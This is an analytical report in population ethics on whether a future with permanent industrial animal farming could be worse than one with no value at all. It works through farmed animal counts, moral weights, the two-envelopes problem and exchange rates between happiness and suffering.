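# Can a permanent future with large-scale animal suffering be worse than a future with no value at all?

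## Which futures are being compared, and what counts as zero?

Industrial animal farming is the raising of animals in very large numbers, usually in close confinement, for meat, milk and eggs. It could end within a few centuries or last as long as human civilisation does. In the first future being compared, a rich society survives for millions of years, its people are mostly happy, its arts and sciences do well, and the farms run the whole time. In the second, the universe contains no being for whom anything could go well or badly. This second future has zero value, and the question is whether the first could have less.

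Animal suffering is already widespread enough to make this a serious question. In the Forethought essay *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) estimate that tens of billions of animals live in misery each year. They think this suffering may well outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing from modern growth. They do not claim that a world which stayed as it is today would be worse than extinction.

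### Who counts, and when a life is worth living

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better or worse. The fullest recent survey of what axiologies imply about humanity's future is *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023), by the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen. He assumes that how good an outcome is does not depend on any particular point of view. A future can therefore be bad overall even if everyone with any power in it is content.

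A being has moral status if it or its interests matter morally in their own right. Many philosophers think the test is sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. By that test, a hen has moral status but a tree does not. Mogensen lists several alternatives. Some philosophers think consciousness is enough, even without pleasant or unpleasant feelings. Others think a being could have preferences that matter without any conscious experience, and a minority think even organisms with no mental life have moral status.

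Philosophers also disagree about whether a mouse's pain counts as much as a human's when the two are equally intense and long. One popular view is that they count equally. Others assign humans a higher moral status, so the human's pain counts for more. Such comparisons depend on the animal's moral weight, which is how much its welfare counts compared with a human's. Mogensen assumes equal status to keep his discussion simple, and leaves readers who prefer a hierarchy to adjust his conclusions.

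Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A life above the zero level of welfare is worth living for that individual, and a life below it is not. Where the zero level lies matters a great deal for farmed animals. An animal that suffers every day may still live above it if the rest of its life is good enough, and a short life with one terrible period may fall below it.

The zero level of a life is easily confused with the zero value of a future. On the total view, which values an outcome by the sum of the welfare in it, an empty universe scores zero, but so does a crowded one in which happiness and misery cancel out. Critical-level views instead value a life at its welfare minus some level above zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on such a view, a future full of happy but very short-lived beings might have negative value, which would make it worse than an empty one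 even though every life in it would be worth living.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, when people decide what to do now. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) makes this precise by splitting the value of an act into its effects up to 2100 and its effects afterwards. If longtermism is true in this sense, the best available act must also be close to the best when judged by its later effects alone. Lock-in occurs when values or institutions become so entrenched that they persist for a very long time, perhaps permanently. Moorhouse and MacAskill count a first generation with the power to lock in its own unreflective values among the errors that could ruin a future. A farming future is one in which industrial animal farming, or something as harmful to animals, has become locked in, by whatever route.

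### Four outcomes

Writers on extinction often slide between outcomes that an axiology has to treat separately. Four of them matter here.

| Outcome | Who still has experiences | Is it a valueless future? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Farming future | People and farmed animals, perhaps wild animals too | No. It contains large goods and large bads |
| End of all sentient life | Nobody | Yes |
| Human extinction, with wild animals surviving | Wild animals | Only if the good and bad in their lives cancel |
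| Universe run by unconscious machines | Nobody | Yes, if only sentient beings have moral status |

People most often confuse the end of humanity with the end of all sentient life. An engineered pandemic could in principle kill every human, but Mogensen notes that it would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related animals, because pathogens spread poorly across large genetic distances. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that such pandemics make up a fifth of the total existential risk for the century. Forethought judges it more likely than not that, if only *Homo sapiens* died out, another species would eventually develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years for which the Earth stays habitable.

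In 1958 R. N. Smart attacked negative utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better the less suffering it contains, by imagining a weapon that kills every human being instantly and painlessly. Everyone would suffer at least a little if they lived on, so the view seems to rank the killing as an improvement. As Mogensen explains, the inference is invalid as stated. The weapon leaves all other animals alive, and nothing in the argument shows that total suffering would fall, as it would if the weapon destroyed all sentient life.

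In the fourth outcome, machines may build, trade and spread between stars, but they have no experiences. Forethought uses a case of this kind as a baseline of roughly zero value: non-sentient AI systems take over and pursue some pointless goal, such as making paperclips. Mogensen imagines a different future, with no human organisms left but billions of minds running on computers, copied long ago from human brains and still much like them. If those minds have experiences, that universe is full of beings who matter morally.

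Here, "valueless future" means either the end of all sentient life or a universe of unconscious machines. One could dispute whether either is neutral.

### Earlier versions of the question

In the middle of the nineteenth century, Arthur Schopenhauer wrote that anyone who tries to picture all the misery under the sun will admit that it would be better if the Earth were as lifeless as the moon. The essay appears in English in *Studies in Pessimism*. He was judging the whole history of life, including the past, and he preferred a planet on which life never began.

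The American philosopher Paul Taylor preferred a different outcome, the third in the table, in which life continues without people. In *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981), he defended an ethics centred on all living things and remarked in passing that the rest of the living world would most likely greet human extinction with a hearty "Good riddance!" The version in *Respect for Nature* (1986) lists the benefits: habitat destruction stops, forests grow back, and the rivers and oceans slowly become clean. The list doesn't mention animal suffering, so a reader who thinks only sentient beings matter could grant every benefit and still not know whether the change was an improvement.

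Derek Parfit, probably the most influential writer on the ethics of future people, wrote at the end of *On What Matters* (2011) that he was inclined to think happiness had exceeded suffering in the parts of the past he knew about. His comments on the future were brief and hopeful. He wrote that our descendants might make it very good, which Mogensen observes is far from saying that they will.

Todd May (2018) was the first of these four to put farmed animals near the centre of the case. In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, an essay for the *New York Times*, he answered that it would be a tragedy and might also be a good thing. He named three ways in which people harm other animals: climate change, the spread of human settlement into wild ecosystems, and factory farming, which creates vast numbers of animals for lives of misery. He weighed these harms against what only humans bring to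 the planet, such as literature, science and a sense of wonder at the world. To compare the two, he asked how many innocent people it would be right to sacrifice to save the works of Shakespeare, and answered that even one would be too many. If saving culture does not justify sacrificing even one person, he argued, it cannot justify the torment of so many animals, unless the moral gap between humans and animals is enormous.

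May's list of what extinction would destroy contains art, science and reflection, but it leaves out the ordinary happiness of the people who would otherwise have lived. On the total view, this happiness is probably the largest item on the human side, and the Shakespeare test does not measure it. He also largely assumed that the harm would persist, writing that there was no reason to expect these practices to diminish any time soon, which falls well short of showing that they will last for ever. The world he compared with ours still has wild animals in it. He conceded that nature is not peaceful, but he did not ask whether these animals would have lives worth living.

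### The past, and what anyone should do

Schopenhauer and Parfit asked, in part, whether everything so far has been worth it. Mogensen sets that question aside and compares possible worlds that share the actual past, including the origin of life on Earth, and differ only in whether humanity dies out by some date. Likewise, the farming future and the valueless future compared here share the same history until they diverge.

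On a view that adds up welfare, the shared past does not affect the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the past was worth −50, the farming future −10 and the valueless future 0. The two complete histories total −60 and −50, so the valueless future is better by 10. If the past was worth +50 instead, the totals are 40 and 50, and the difference is still 10. (The past can affect the comparison on theories that average welfare over all of history.) Someone can therefore accept Parfit's favourable verdict on the past and still think a farming future worse than nothing, or reject that verdict and think the future well worth having. Parfit (2017) himself separated the value of the future from that of the past when he imagined successors whose lives would be good but would not justify earlier suffering.

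Ranking a farming future below nothing does not settle what anyone should do, or permit anyone to bring about either outcome. Mogensen assumes that the goodness of outcomes has some bearing on right action, but he does not assume consequentialism, the view that nothing else does. A person can think an outcome would be better and still think it wrong to bring about, for example because doing so means killing people or breaking promises. In *Better Futures*, the series that contains his essay with Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) says that someone may hope a gamble is taken, in the sense of thinking its prospects more valuable, and still think it very wrong to impose large risks on other people. Similarly, May said he had no final answer on whether people now alive should end their lives for the animals' sake, but he distinguished sharply between them, who have much to lose, and people who would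 never come to exist.

### A scale with extinction at zero

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a scale that shows how far apart two futures are, not just which is better. Extinction has the value 0 and a best feasible future has the value 1. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, according to a well-informed estimate of the probabilities. This is roughly what humanity would achieve if it were exceptionally lucky and wise.

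Every other value comes from comparing gambles. Take some future F that lies between the two fixed points. Compare getting F for certain with a gamble that gives the best future with probability p and extinction otherwise. If the two are equally good when p is 0.3, then F is worth 0.3. By the same rule, the best future is more than twice as good as F exactly when a coin toss between the best future and extinction is better than F for certain. Nobody has to count units of happiness for this to work. All it takes is a ranking of gambles that obeys four conditions from expected utility theory:

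- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into two gambles in the same proportion does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if one outcome lies between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.

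Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some reasonable moral views break these conditions, for instance by treating certain outcomes as incomparable.

The zero on this scale is a convention, like zero on the Celsius scale. Calling a future negative means only that it is worse than the outcome set at zero, so the choice of that outcome matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction as the human population falling to zero with no morally valuable successor, which allows wild animals to survive. The companion paper from Forethought instead assigns zero to the total extinction of Earth-originating life. The second choice makes the comparison with a farming future cleaner, because it leaves nobody on Earth whose welfare could make the outcome better or worse than zero. From here on, "extinction" on the value scale means this total extinction.

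### Below zero

The gamble that defines positive values cannot reach a future worse than extinction. Any mixture of the best future and extinction is at least as good as extinction, so no such mixture can be as bad as F. The remedy is to put extinction in the middle. Suppose F is worth −k, where k is some positive number, and consider a gamble with probability p of the best future and probability 1 − p of F. It is exactly as good as extinction when its expected value is zero:

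p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = 0, which gives p = k/(1 + k).

A future is worth −k if extinction is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best future with probability k/(1 + k) and the future in question otherwise. A farming future worth −1 is as far below extinction as the best future is above it, so an even chance of each is exactly as good as extinction. If k = 0.25, the probability is 0.25/1.25, or one fifth. A person who gave the farming future that value would see a one-in-five chance of the best future as just enough to make up for a four-in-five chance of endless farming.

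Much larger values of k are possible. In an illustration of how to act under moral uncertainty, Moorhouse and MacAskill score the worst feasible future at −1 on two utilitarian views and at −10,000 on a third, which limits how good a future can be but not how bad. With k = 10,000 in the formula, the best future must have a probability of about 99.99% for the gamble to be as good as extinction. These scores are invented, and the worst feasible future need not be one with farms.

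A small k is small only relative to the best feasible future, and it can represent suffering far beyond anything in history. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. On views where value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses, Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that even an ideal society filling the Milky Way would reach only one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value. A farming future confined to the Earth would then score a minute fraction below zero even if it contained billions of years of agony.

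The scale also assumes continuity, which some people will reject. Lexical views hold that no amount of happiness can offset certain kinds of suffering. If a farming future contains suffering of that kind, any chance of that future makes the gamble worse than extinction, so no probability short of certainty balances the two sides and k is undefined.

### How a negative future can drop out of sight

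Forethought sets priorities using a model in which the expected value of the future is roughly Surviving (S) times Flourishing (F). S is the probability that nothing happens this century to guarantee a future of near-zero value, and F is the expected value of the future if no such event happens. MacAskill gives S = 0.8 and F = 0.1 as an illustration close to his own views, which makes the expected value 0.08, or 8% of the value of the best feasible future.

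"Near-zero" here means within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on either side. The model treats every failure to survive as worth about nothing, so it has no separate category for outcomes worse than nothing. A farming future worth −0.25 is well outside the near-zero band, so it counts as survival and lowers the average F. A farming future on a single planet falls inside the band when the best future spans billions of galaxies, so the model rounds it to zero, along with the empty universe.

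Averaging can hide the risk of a future worse than extinction. If survival is certain to bring a future worth 0.1, F is 0.1. F is also 0.1 if survival brings a 90% chance of a future worth 0.2 and a 10% chance of a farming future worth −0.8. With the same S, the model gives both cases the same score, although only the second carries any risk of a future worse than extinction. Expected value is supposed to average, but someone who wants to know whether a particular future is worse than nothing has to look at that future's value before the averaging.

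Forethought also assumes that F is positive, which makes a higher chance of survival an improvement. MacAskill acknowledges that his series is mostly about making good futures better and largely leaves out net-negative ones. He writes that people should still take risks of astronomical suffering seriously, and that for some values these risks might be the top priority.

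## Does the suffering of farmed animals outweigh the good in human lives?

On the total view, a farming future is worse than a valueless future if the suffering on its farms outweighs all the good in it. The simplest comparison counts only people and farmed animals, and lets one unit of suffering cancel one unit of happiness. If suffering is given extra weight, less of it is needed to make the total negative.

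### The break-even condition

Take a single moment in such a future. For every living person there are n farmed animals. The average person lives at a distance h above the zero level of welfare, and the average farmed animal lives at a distance b below it. The moral weight m converts an animal's welfare into human terms. Net welfare per person is then h − (n × m × b), and the total is negative when

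n × m × b > h.

These terms need a common scale. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares welfare across species, uses the "welfare range", the gap between the best and worst states an individual can be in. It puts an average person in full health at the top of the human range. Let h = 1 be that person's welfare, and b = 1 the worst state an animal of a given species can be in. If both ranges extend equally far above and below zero, m is the animal's range divided by the human one.

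Suppose there are ten animals per person, each with a moral weight of 0.1 and living halfway down the negative part of its welfare range. Together they suffer 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 units per person, so the total is negative only if the average person's welfare is below 0.5. With several species, the left side is the sum of one such product per species. A species whose members have lives worth living has a negative b, which lowers the sum.

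If the condition holds at every moment, the future as a whole has negative value, and the longer it lasts, the worse it is. But n could change. For example, if civilisation spread to other planets and left its farms behind, n would fall and the total could become positive.

Nobody has measured h, so 0.8 is used here as an illustration. It would mean that the average person loses a fifth of the good of a healthy life to illness and hardship. A richer and happier society would have a higher h.

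### How many farmed animals there are

The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) publishes yearly counts of slaughtered land animals. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) puts the total for 2024 at 87.9 billion, up 1.85% from 2023, while the human population grew 0.87%. Most of these animals are chickens. Ducks are a distant second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined.

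The FAO records fish by weight, not by number. The Fishcount project estimates that 133 billion farmed finfish (range 86 to 181 billion) and 630 billion farmed crustaceans (range 310 to 950 billion) were killed in 2022. According to Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed decapod crustaceans*, 230 to 780 billion of the crustaceans were shrimps and prawns, and the rest were crayfish, crabs and lobsters. None of these figures includes animals that died during rearing. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* reports a nine-fold rise in the number of farmed finfish between 1990 and 2019, based on a peer-reviewed study.

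The condition concerns animals alive at the same time as the people, so n should be the number of animals alive at any one time, not the number slaughtered each year. In a forecast of farmed animal numbers, Rethink Priorities estimates that farms slaughter 76.2 billion broilers (chickens raised for meat) a year but hold 10.1 billion at any time, which implies a life of about seven weeks. Farms kill 133.6 billion finfish a year and hold 222.6 billion at any time. Using annual deaths for n would therefore overstate the number of broilers more than sevenfold and understate the number of finfish by about 40%.

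The forecast leaves out laying hens and mammals. *Estimates of global captive vertebrate numbers* gives an FAO figure of 23.7 billion chickens of all kinds alive in 2018. *The scale of animal agriculture*, which multiplies animal numbers by moral weights, gives mammal numbers and a human population of 8.1 billion.

| Group | Killed per year (billions) | Alive at one time (billions) | Alive per human |
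| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chickens | 75 | 23.7 | 2.9 |
| Pigs | 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Cattle and buffaloes | 0.34 | 1.7 | 0.21 |
| Sheep and goats | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.27 |
| Finfish | 134 | 223 | 27.5 |
| Shrimps | 440 | 230 | 28.4 |

The fish and shrimp numbers are the least certain in the table. *The scale of animal agriculture* gives a figure of 103 billion farmed fish alive at a time, less than half the number in the table. Rethink Priorities' 90% interval for shrimp is 150 to 370 billion. For most fish species, Rethink Priorities had no data on age at harvest or on mortality, so it used the median of the species that had data.

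Farmed insects could soon rival both groups in number. Rethink Priorities estimates that about 38 billion farmed black soldier flies and mealworms are alive at any time and expects 417 billion by 2033, with an interval of 112 billion to 1.7 trillion. The growth depends largely on whether insect farms can make a profit.

### Are their lives below zero?

The case is strongest for chickens. They make up over 99% of farmed land animals in the United States, according to *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals* (John and Sebo 2020). Large confinement operations hold 99.9% of chickens raised for meat and 98.2% of those kept for eggs. A hen in a battery cage shares it with three to eight others and cannot stretch her wings or turn around. Because hens under this stress peck one another, workers cut off the tip of her beak with a hot blade, which causes lasting pain. She lays about 300 eggs a year.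 Chickens raised for meat grow so fast that many have chronic leg pain and sit in their own excrement until they develop sores. John and Sebo conclude that the birds' welfare is profoundly negative.

Browning and Veit, in *Longtermism and Animals* (2025), reach a similar conclusion about farmed animals in general. They add the example of the breeding sow, which farmers often keep in a stall too small to turn around in, with no material for the nest she is strongly driven to build. They argue that these animals have constant bad experiences and few chances of good ones. Both claims are necessary, because a life with many injuries has negative value only if the good in it doesn't make up for the suffering.

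Attempts to measure farm suffering mostly deal with the first part. The Welfare Footprint Project sorts pain into four intensities (annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating) and estimates how long an animal spends in each. Rethink Priorities' *Quantifying and prioritizing shrimp welfare threats* applies these categories to 18 sources of harm on shrimp farms. For each source, it estimates how many shrimps are affected, how much it hurts and for how long, counting mental distress as well as physical pain. This is a good way to find out which harms to tackle first. Turning the hours into a value for b also requires judging how many hours of annoying pain equal one hour of disabling pain, and how much pleasure the animal has in the rest of its time.

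Hardly anyone has tried to place a farmed animal on a scale from 0 to 1. Rethink Priorities, to illustrate its method, supposes that a hen in a conventional cage lives halfway down the negative part of her range (b = 0.5) and a cage-free hen a quarter of the way down (b = 0.25). The numbers are invented, but they show what an answer would look like and how a hen could leave the cage and still have a life not worth living.

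Some farmed animals may well have lives worth living. John and Sebo mention certain grass-fed cattle, and imagine chickens genetically engineered to feel no pain. An old argument called the "logic of the larder" builds on such cases. If a steer has a life worth living and would never have existed without demand for beef, then on the total view, buying the beef makes the world better. The economist Robin Hanson has argued on these grounds that such meat is moral and vegetables are immoral.

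Critics have answered the larger argument in several ways, but not all of their answers bear on whether a farming future would be better or worse than nothing. Some philosophers reject consequentialism and say that farming wrongs animals even when their lives are good. This is a claim about right action, so it doesn't change the value of the outcome. Others, such as Matheny and Chan, reply that the money and land would do more good elsewhere. Browning and Veit make the same point by noting that large colonies of happy mice would cost far less than the livestock industry does. That reply shows at most that a farming future with contented animals would not be the best one, and such a future would still be better than an empty universe.

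The number of animals of each kind limits the larder argument. There is about half an animal per person for cattle, buffaloes, sheep and goats combined, compared with nearly three chickens and more than fifty fish and shrimps. There is much less evidence for fish and shrimps than for hens, and Rethink Priorities says that very little is known about the experiences of invertebrates on farms.

### How much one animal's welfare counts

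A moral weight can mix how intense an animal's feelings can be with how much a feeling of a given intensity counts when an animal has it. Two people may therefore end up with the same m for different reasons, one because they think a chicken feels pain only faintly, the other because they think its pain matters less than equally intense human pain.

John and Sebo, like the early utilitarians, accept that equal pain deserves equal weight. This principle covers only how much a feeling counts, so it gives m = 1 only if animals' best and worst experiences are as intense as ours.

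People who believe in graded moral status, such as the philosopher Shelly Kagan, reject the principle and rank humans above other animals. In the condition, m is then also multiplied by status. With a status of 0.2, a hen whose feelings were half as intense as a human's would have a moral weight of 0.1. Rethink Priorities says this view is very hard to defend, but agrees that anyone who holds it may reasonably discount the group's estimates by some factor.

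A third method weights an animal by its neuron count divided by ours, on the assumption that some property relevant to welfare grows with the number of neurons. A chicken has very roughly 200 million neurons and a human 86 billion, so m is about 0.0023, and it takes some 430 chickens to match one person. MacAskill uses this method in his book *What We Owe the Future*. Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* (2022) reports that humans collectively have 30 times as many neurons as all farmed animals.

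Browning and Veit call weighting by neuron count unconvincing, and Rethink Priorities is sceptical of using it as the sole measure. Nothing about brains requires welfare to rise in proportion to the number of neurons. If it rose with the square root instead, the same neuron counts would give the chicken a weight of about 0.05, twenty times higher than under proportional weighting.

Rethink Priorities used a more elaborate method in a project led by the philosopher Bob Fischer. The researchers assumed that equal welfare counts equally, and they assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. They then considered the functions of such experiences, which may help an animal to learn, to choose between options, or to register that something is good or bad. They searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for more than 90 traits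 linked to those functions, such as the ability to stop a behaviour that no longer brings a reward. They fed the results into several models and ran simulations to produce a distribution of welfare ranges for each species.

The project then adjusted the ranges to allow for the possibility that some animals have more moments of experience per second than humans do, and multiplied each range by the probability that the species is sentient. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, a copy of the project's tables, gives average probabilities of 0.93 for pigs, 0.88 for chickens and 0.45 for salmon.

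The final medians are 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens, 0.056 for salmon and 0.031 for shrimps. The chicken figure compares the intensity of experience at a moment. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person, because a person lives far longer than a chicken. Comparisons of populations alive at one time need no further adjustment for lifespan, because shorter lives already reduce the number of animals alive at any one time. Rethink Priorities suspects that fish score below pigs and chickens largely because scientists have studied them less.

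### Working the condition

This calculation uses Rethink Priorities' median welfare range for each species and assumes that every farmed animal's welfare is halfway down the negative part of its range, like that of the caged hen in the illustration. It uses the salmon figure for all finfish.

| Group | Moral weight (5th to 95th percentile) | n × m | n × m × b, with b = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
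| Pigs | 0.515 (0.005 to 1.031) | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Chickens | 0.332 (0.002 to 0.869) | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Finfish | 0.056 (0 to 0.513) | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| Shrimps | 0.031 (0 to 1.149) | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Total | | 3.45 | 1.73 |

The farms cause 1.73 units of suffering for each person, and the average person has 0.8 units of welfare. The total is −0.93 per person, so a future in these proportions is worse than one with no value. Human welfare would have to more than double for the total to reach zero.

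Leaving out cattle, buffaloes, sheep and goats makes little difference. If they all lived halfway up the positive part of their range, and each had a moral weight of 0.5 (the guess in *The scale of animal agriculture*), their good lives would reduce the 1.73 by only 0.12.

Weighting animals by neuron count gives the opposite answer. If human neurons outnumber those of farmed animals by 30 to 1, the sum of n × m over all species is about 0.033. With b = 0.5, farm suffering comes to 0.017 per person and the total is +0.78. Even if every farmed animal spent its whole life in its worst possible state, the suffering would cancel only about 4% of the human good. With these weights and b = 0.5, the farming future is negative only if suffering counts nearly 50 times as much as an equal amount of good.

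The choice of moral weights decides the result, because the sum of n × m is about a hundred times larger with Rethink Priorities' weights than with neuron counts. The other terms cannot change the total as much. The two estimates of the number of farmed fish differ by a factor of about two, and h would be hard to change by much more than that. The value of b matters when the moral weights are high. With Rethink Priorities' medians, the total is negative if b exceeds 0.23, so universal cage-free conditions, at 0.25, would leave it just below zero.

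The negative total in the table also depends on the weights given to fish and shrimps. Pigs and chickens alone contribute 0.52 units of suffering, which is less than the 0.8 units of good in human lives. They would outweigh that good only if b exceeded 0.77. Someone who is sure that factory-farmed hens have terrible lives, and gives them a high moral weight, can therefore still consistently think that today's world has a positive balance if they doubt that fish feel much.

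There are about 59 farmed animals per person. If we weight every species equally (m = 1), the total turns negative once b exceeds 0.014, so an average farmed life would only have to be very slightly bad for the suffering of farmed animals to outweigh the good in human lives.

### Browning and Veit's argument from numbers

Browning and Veit argue that animals could dominate longtermist calculations for the same reason future people do, which is their number. Longtermists expect future people to vastly outnumber those alive now. But vertebrates already outnumber humans by more than 100,000 to one, and the million billion or so in the oceans today equal a low estimate of how many people will ever live. Many of these animals suffer, and present actions might change how their successors live. Browning and Veit conclude that animals are likely to outweigh humans by several orders of magnitude unless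 they are given an extremely low, perhaps implausibly low, weight.

They are partly responding to the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who left animals out of his model of the far future and suggested that including them would probably change the results by no more than a factor of ten to a hundred. Even if he is right about the size of the change, the omission could be serious. In the calculation with Rethink Priorities' medians, farm suffering is only about twice as large as human welfare, yet that is enough to make an otherwise good future worse than one with no value.

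But the ratio of 100,000 to one comes almost entirely from wild fish. *Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?* argues for a similar conclusion and also relies on wild animals. Its most cautious model leaves out nearly all invertebrates and discounts the remaining animals for doubtful sentience and lower moral weight. Humans still make up less than 0.5% of the weighted total, and it would take about 1.6 trillion people to match the animals. The essay describes its moral weights as somewhat arbitrary, but the animals' weights would have to be 200 times too high for the human and animal totals to be equal.

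With b = 0.5 and 59 farmed animals per person, the total is negative only if the animals' average moral weight exceeds about 0.027. With 100,000 animals per person, a weight of 0.000016 would be enough. The first threshold is close to Rethink Priorities' median for a shrimp, so someone could put the average below it without holding an extreme view about animals. Including wild animals would push the total towards negative only if their lives were bad on balance. Browning and Veit doubt that suffering outweighs good experience in the wild, and think the case against farms is clearer.

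They did not put numbers on any of this. They suspect that a full calculation would show stronger reasons to help animals than to help humans, but they argue only that decisions about the long-term future should give animals much more weight than they do now.

### How much should uncertain weights decide?

Rethink Priorities describes its estimates as the best available, but still placeholders. Its interval for a chicken runs from 0.002 to 0.869. The sum of n × m would be about 0.006 if every species in the table had the lowest weight in its interval, and 49 if every species had the highest. (This exaggerates the spread, because the true weights are unlikely to lie all at one end.) With a range this wide, the sum is little help in determining whether a total is positive.

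Modest changes in philosophical assumptions can reverse the negative result. Rethink Priorities estimates that rejecting hedonism might lower the animals' weights by about two thirds. This would reduce farm suffering in the table from 1.73 to 0.58, below the human figure of 0.8. On the view that moral status comes in degrees, discounting the animals' suffering by more than about half would also reverse the result.

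Some readers also suspect that researchers' starting opinions affect their weights. In a discussion of *Weighing Animal Worth*, an online post about comparing people and animals, participants disagreed about whether it is unusually pro-animal to start from the intuition that a human year is worth 100 to 1,000 chicken years. A weight based on a chicken's neuron count falls within that range. Rethink Priorities' median estimate, that a moment of a chicken's experience is potentially a third as intense as a human's, falls far outside it. The critic in that exchange predicted that most people who looked into the question deeply would come to give animals more weight than they had at first.

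Averaging across competing estimates of a chicken's weight gives a result that depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Suppose someone thinks Rethink Priorities' weights and neuron counts are equally likely to be right. Measured in units of human welfare, a chicken has a weight of either 0.332 or 0.0023, and the average is 0.167. Measured in units of chicken welfare, a human has a weight of either 3 or 430, and the average is about 217, which makes the chicken worth 0.0046. The same beliefs yield two weights for a chicken that differ by a factor of 36.

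The choice of unit can change whether the future's total value is positive or negative. The average of −0.93 and +0.78 is slightly negative in human units, but in animal units the total is strongly positive because the large value that neuron counts give to each human dominates the average. Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle about money with the same structure. It is the strongest objection to relying on uncertain weights to answer the question, because better data on the number of hens, or on how they live, would not remove it. Resolving it would require a reason to hold either the value of human welfare or the value of animal welfare fixed across the rival theories.

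Using the mean also tends to give the most influence to the animals people understand least. Rethink Priorities' median for shrimps is 0.031, but 5% of the distribution lies above 1.149, which is enough to make the mean at least 0.057. Anyone who uses the mean, as expected-value reasoning normally requires, gets an n × m of at least 1.6 for shrimps instead of 0.88. *The scale of animal agriculture* applies the same reasoning to brine shrimp larvae, which fish farms use as feed. About 1.5 trillion are alive at a time, and the paper gives each a guessed weight of 0.0002. Its author is still inclined to ignore them altogether, perhaps no matter how many there are.

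Rethink Priorities replies that people have to make decisions long before the research is finished, and that leaving animals out because their weights are uncertain gives them a weight of zero, which is more extreme than any of its median estimates. It sees no good argument for putting the probability that pigs, chickens, carp or salmon are sentient below 30%. This reply supports Browning and Veit's weaker claim, since a weight that might be substantial belongs in the calculation, but it does not establish whether a future with farming would be better or worse than nothing. On the total view with suffering and happiness counted equally, someone who accepts weights near Rethink Priorities' medians and thinks that farmed fish and shrimps have bad enough lives should judge a future that permanently keeps today's proportions of humans and farmed animals to be worse than nothing. Someone who instead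 weights animals by their number of neurons should judge that future to be well worth having.

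## How much happiness does it take to offset suffering?

The exchange rate is the amount of happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering. This report has so far assumed a rate of one. Many people think the rate should be higher, and some think no amount of happiness can offset the worst suffering. Views range from a finite rate to no rate at all.

Suppose a future has a hundred billion flourishing people and one farmed animal living in agony for every thousand of them, or a hundred million animals in all. Each human life scores +1 and each animal's life scores −1. This scoring gives animal suffering generous weight, because it assumes that the animals live as long as people do, that their welfare counts in full, and that their agony is as far below zero as a flourishing life is above it. The example also has far fewer farmed animals per person than today, when farms hold about 59 for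 each person.

| View | What offsets an animal's agony | Animals in agony per thousand people that make the future worse than nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weighting | An equal amount of happiness | More than 1,000 |
| Exchange rate of 3 | Three times as much happiness | More than 333 |
| Critical-level view, level at 0.2 | Only the part of each person's welfare above the level | More than 667 |
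| Lexical view | Nothing, if the agony is past the threshold | One animal in the whole future is enough |
| Negative utilitarianism | Nothing | None, if any person ever suffers |

The rate of 3 and the level of 0.2 are only illustrations.

### Finite exchange rates

Classical utilitarians give equal amounts of happiness and suffering equal weight. For them, the agony of a hundred million animals lowers the value of the imagined future by 0.1 per cent, from 100 billion flourishing lives to 99.9 billion.

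Weak negative utilitarians also count happiness, but they give suffering more weight. The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist placed themselves in "the negative utilitarian family", according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”*. If it takes three units of happiness to offset one unit of suffering, the imagined future is worth 99.7 billion units. Its value is negative only if it takes more than 1,000.

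Giving suffering modestly more weight than happiness matters more when the totals are close. In the earlier calculation with Rethink Priorities' median weights, pigs and chickens experienced 0.52 units of suffering per person, against 0.8 units of human welfare. If it takes just over 1.5 units of happiness to offset one unit of suffering, the balance is negative even without counting fish.

Two people can require the same large amount of happiness to offset suffering for different reasons. Suppose someone thinks it takes a thousand happy days to make up for one day of torture. If her reason is that torture is a thousand times as intense as the happiness, she agrees with classical utilitarians about value. She disagrees with them only if she thinks torture counts for more than equally intense happiness.

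### How people make the trade

In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked Americans recruited online versions of this question. In one experiment with 474 participants, one group imagined a world of 1,000 people, each either extremely happy, as if falling in love, or extremely unhappy, as if being tortured. They stated what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than that it didn't. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. A second group imagined that everyone had both kinds of experience, and answered on average that people would have to be happy 75% of the time.

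Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so the researchers told 278 other participants that the experiences were mild and exactly equal in intensity, and that anyone who had an hour of each would find the two hours neutral overall. The average amount of happiness needed to offset suffering fell to 62% of people and 60% of the time, a ratio of about 1.5. The asymmetry was smaller but remained on average. Many people apparently weigh happiness and suffering equally, since the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%.

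A further experiment, with 356 participants, varied the intensities. It used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. These are the average percentages of happy people that participants required:

| | Extreme suffering | Mild suffering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme happiness | 72% | 62% |
| Mild happiness | 82% | 65% |

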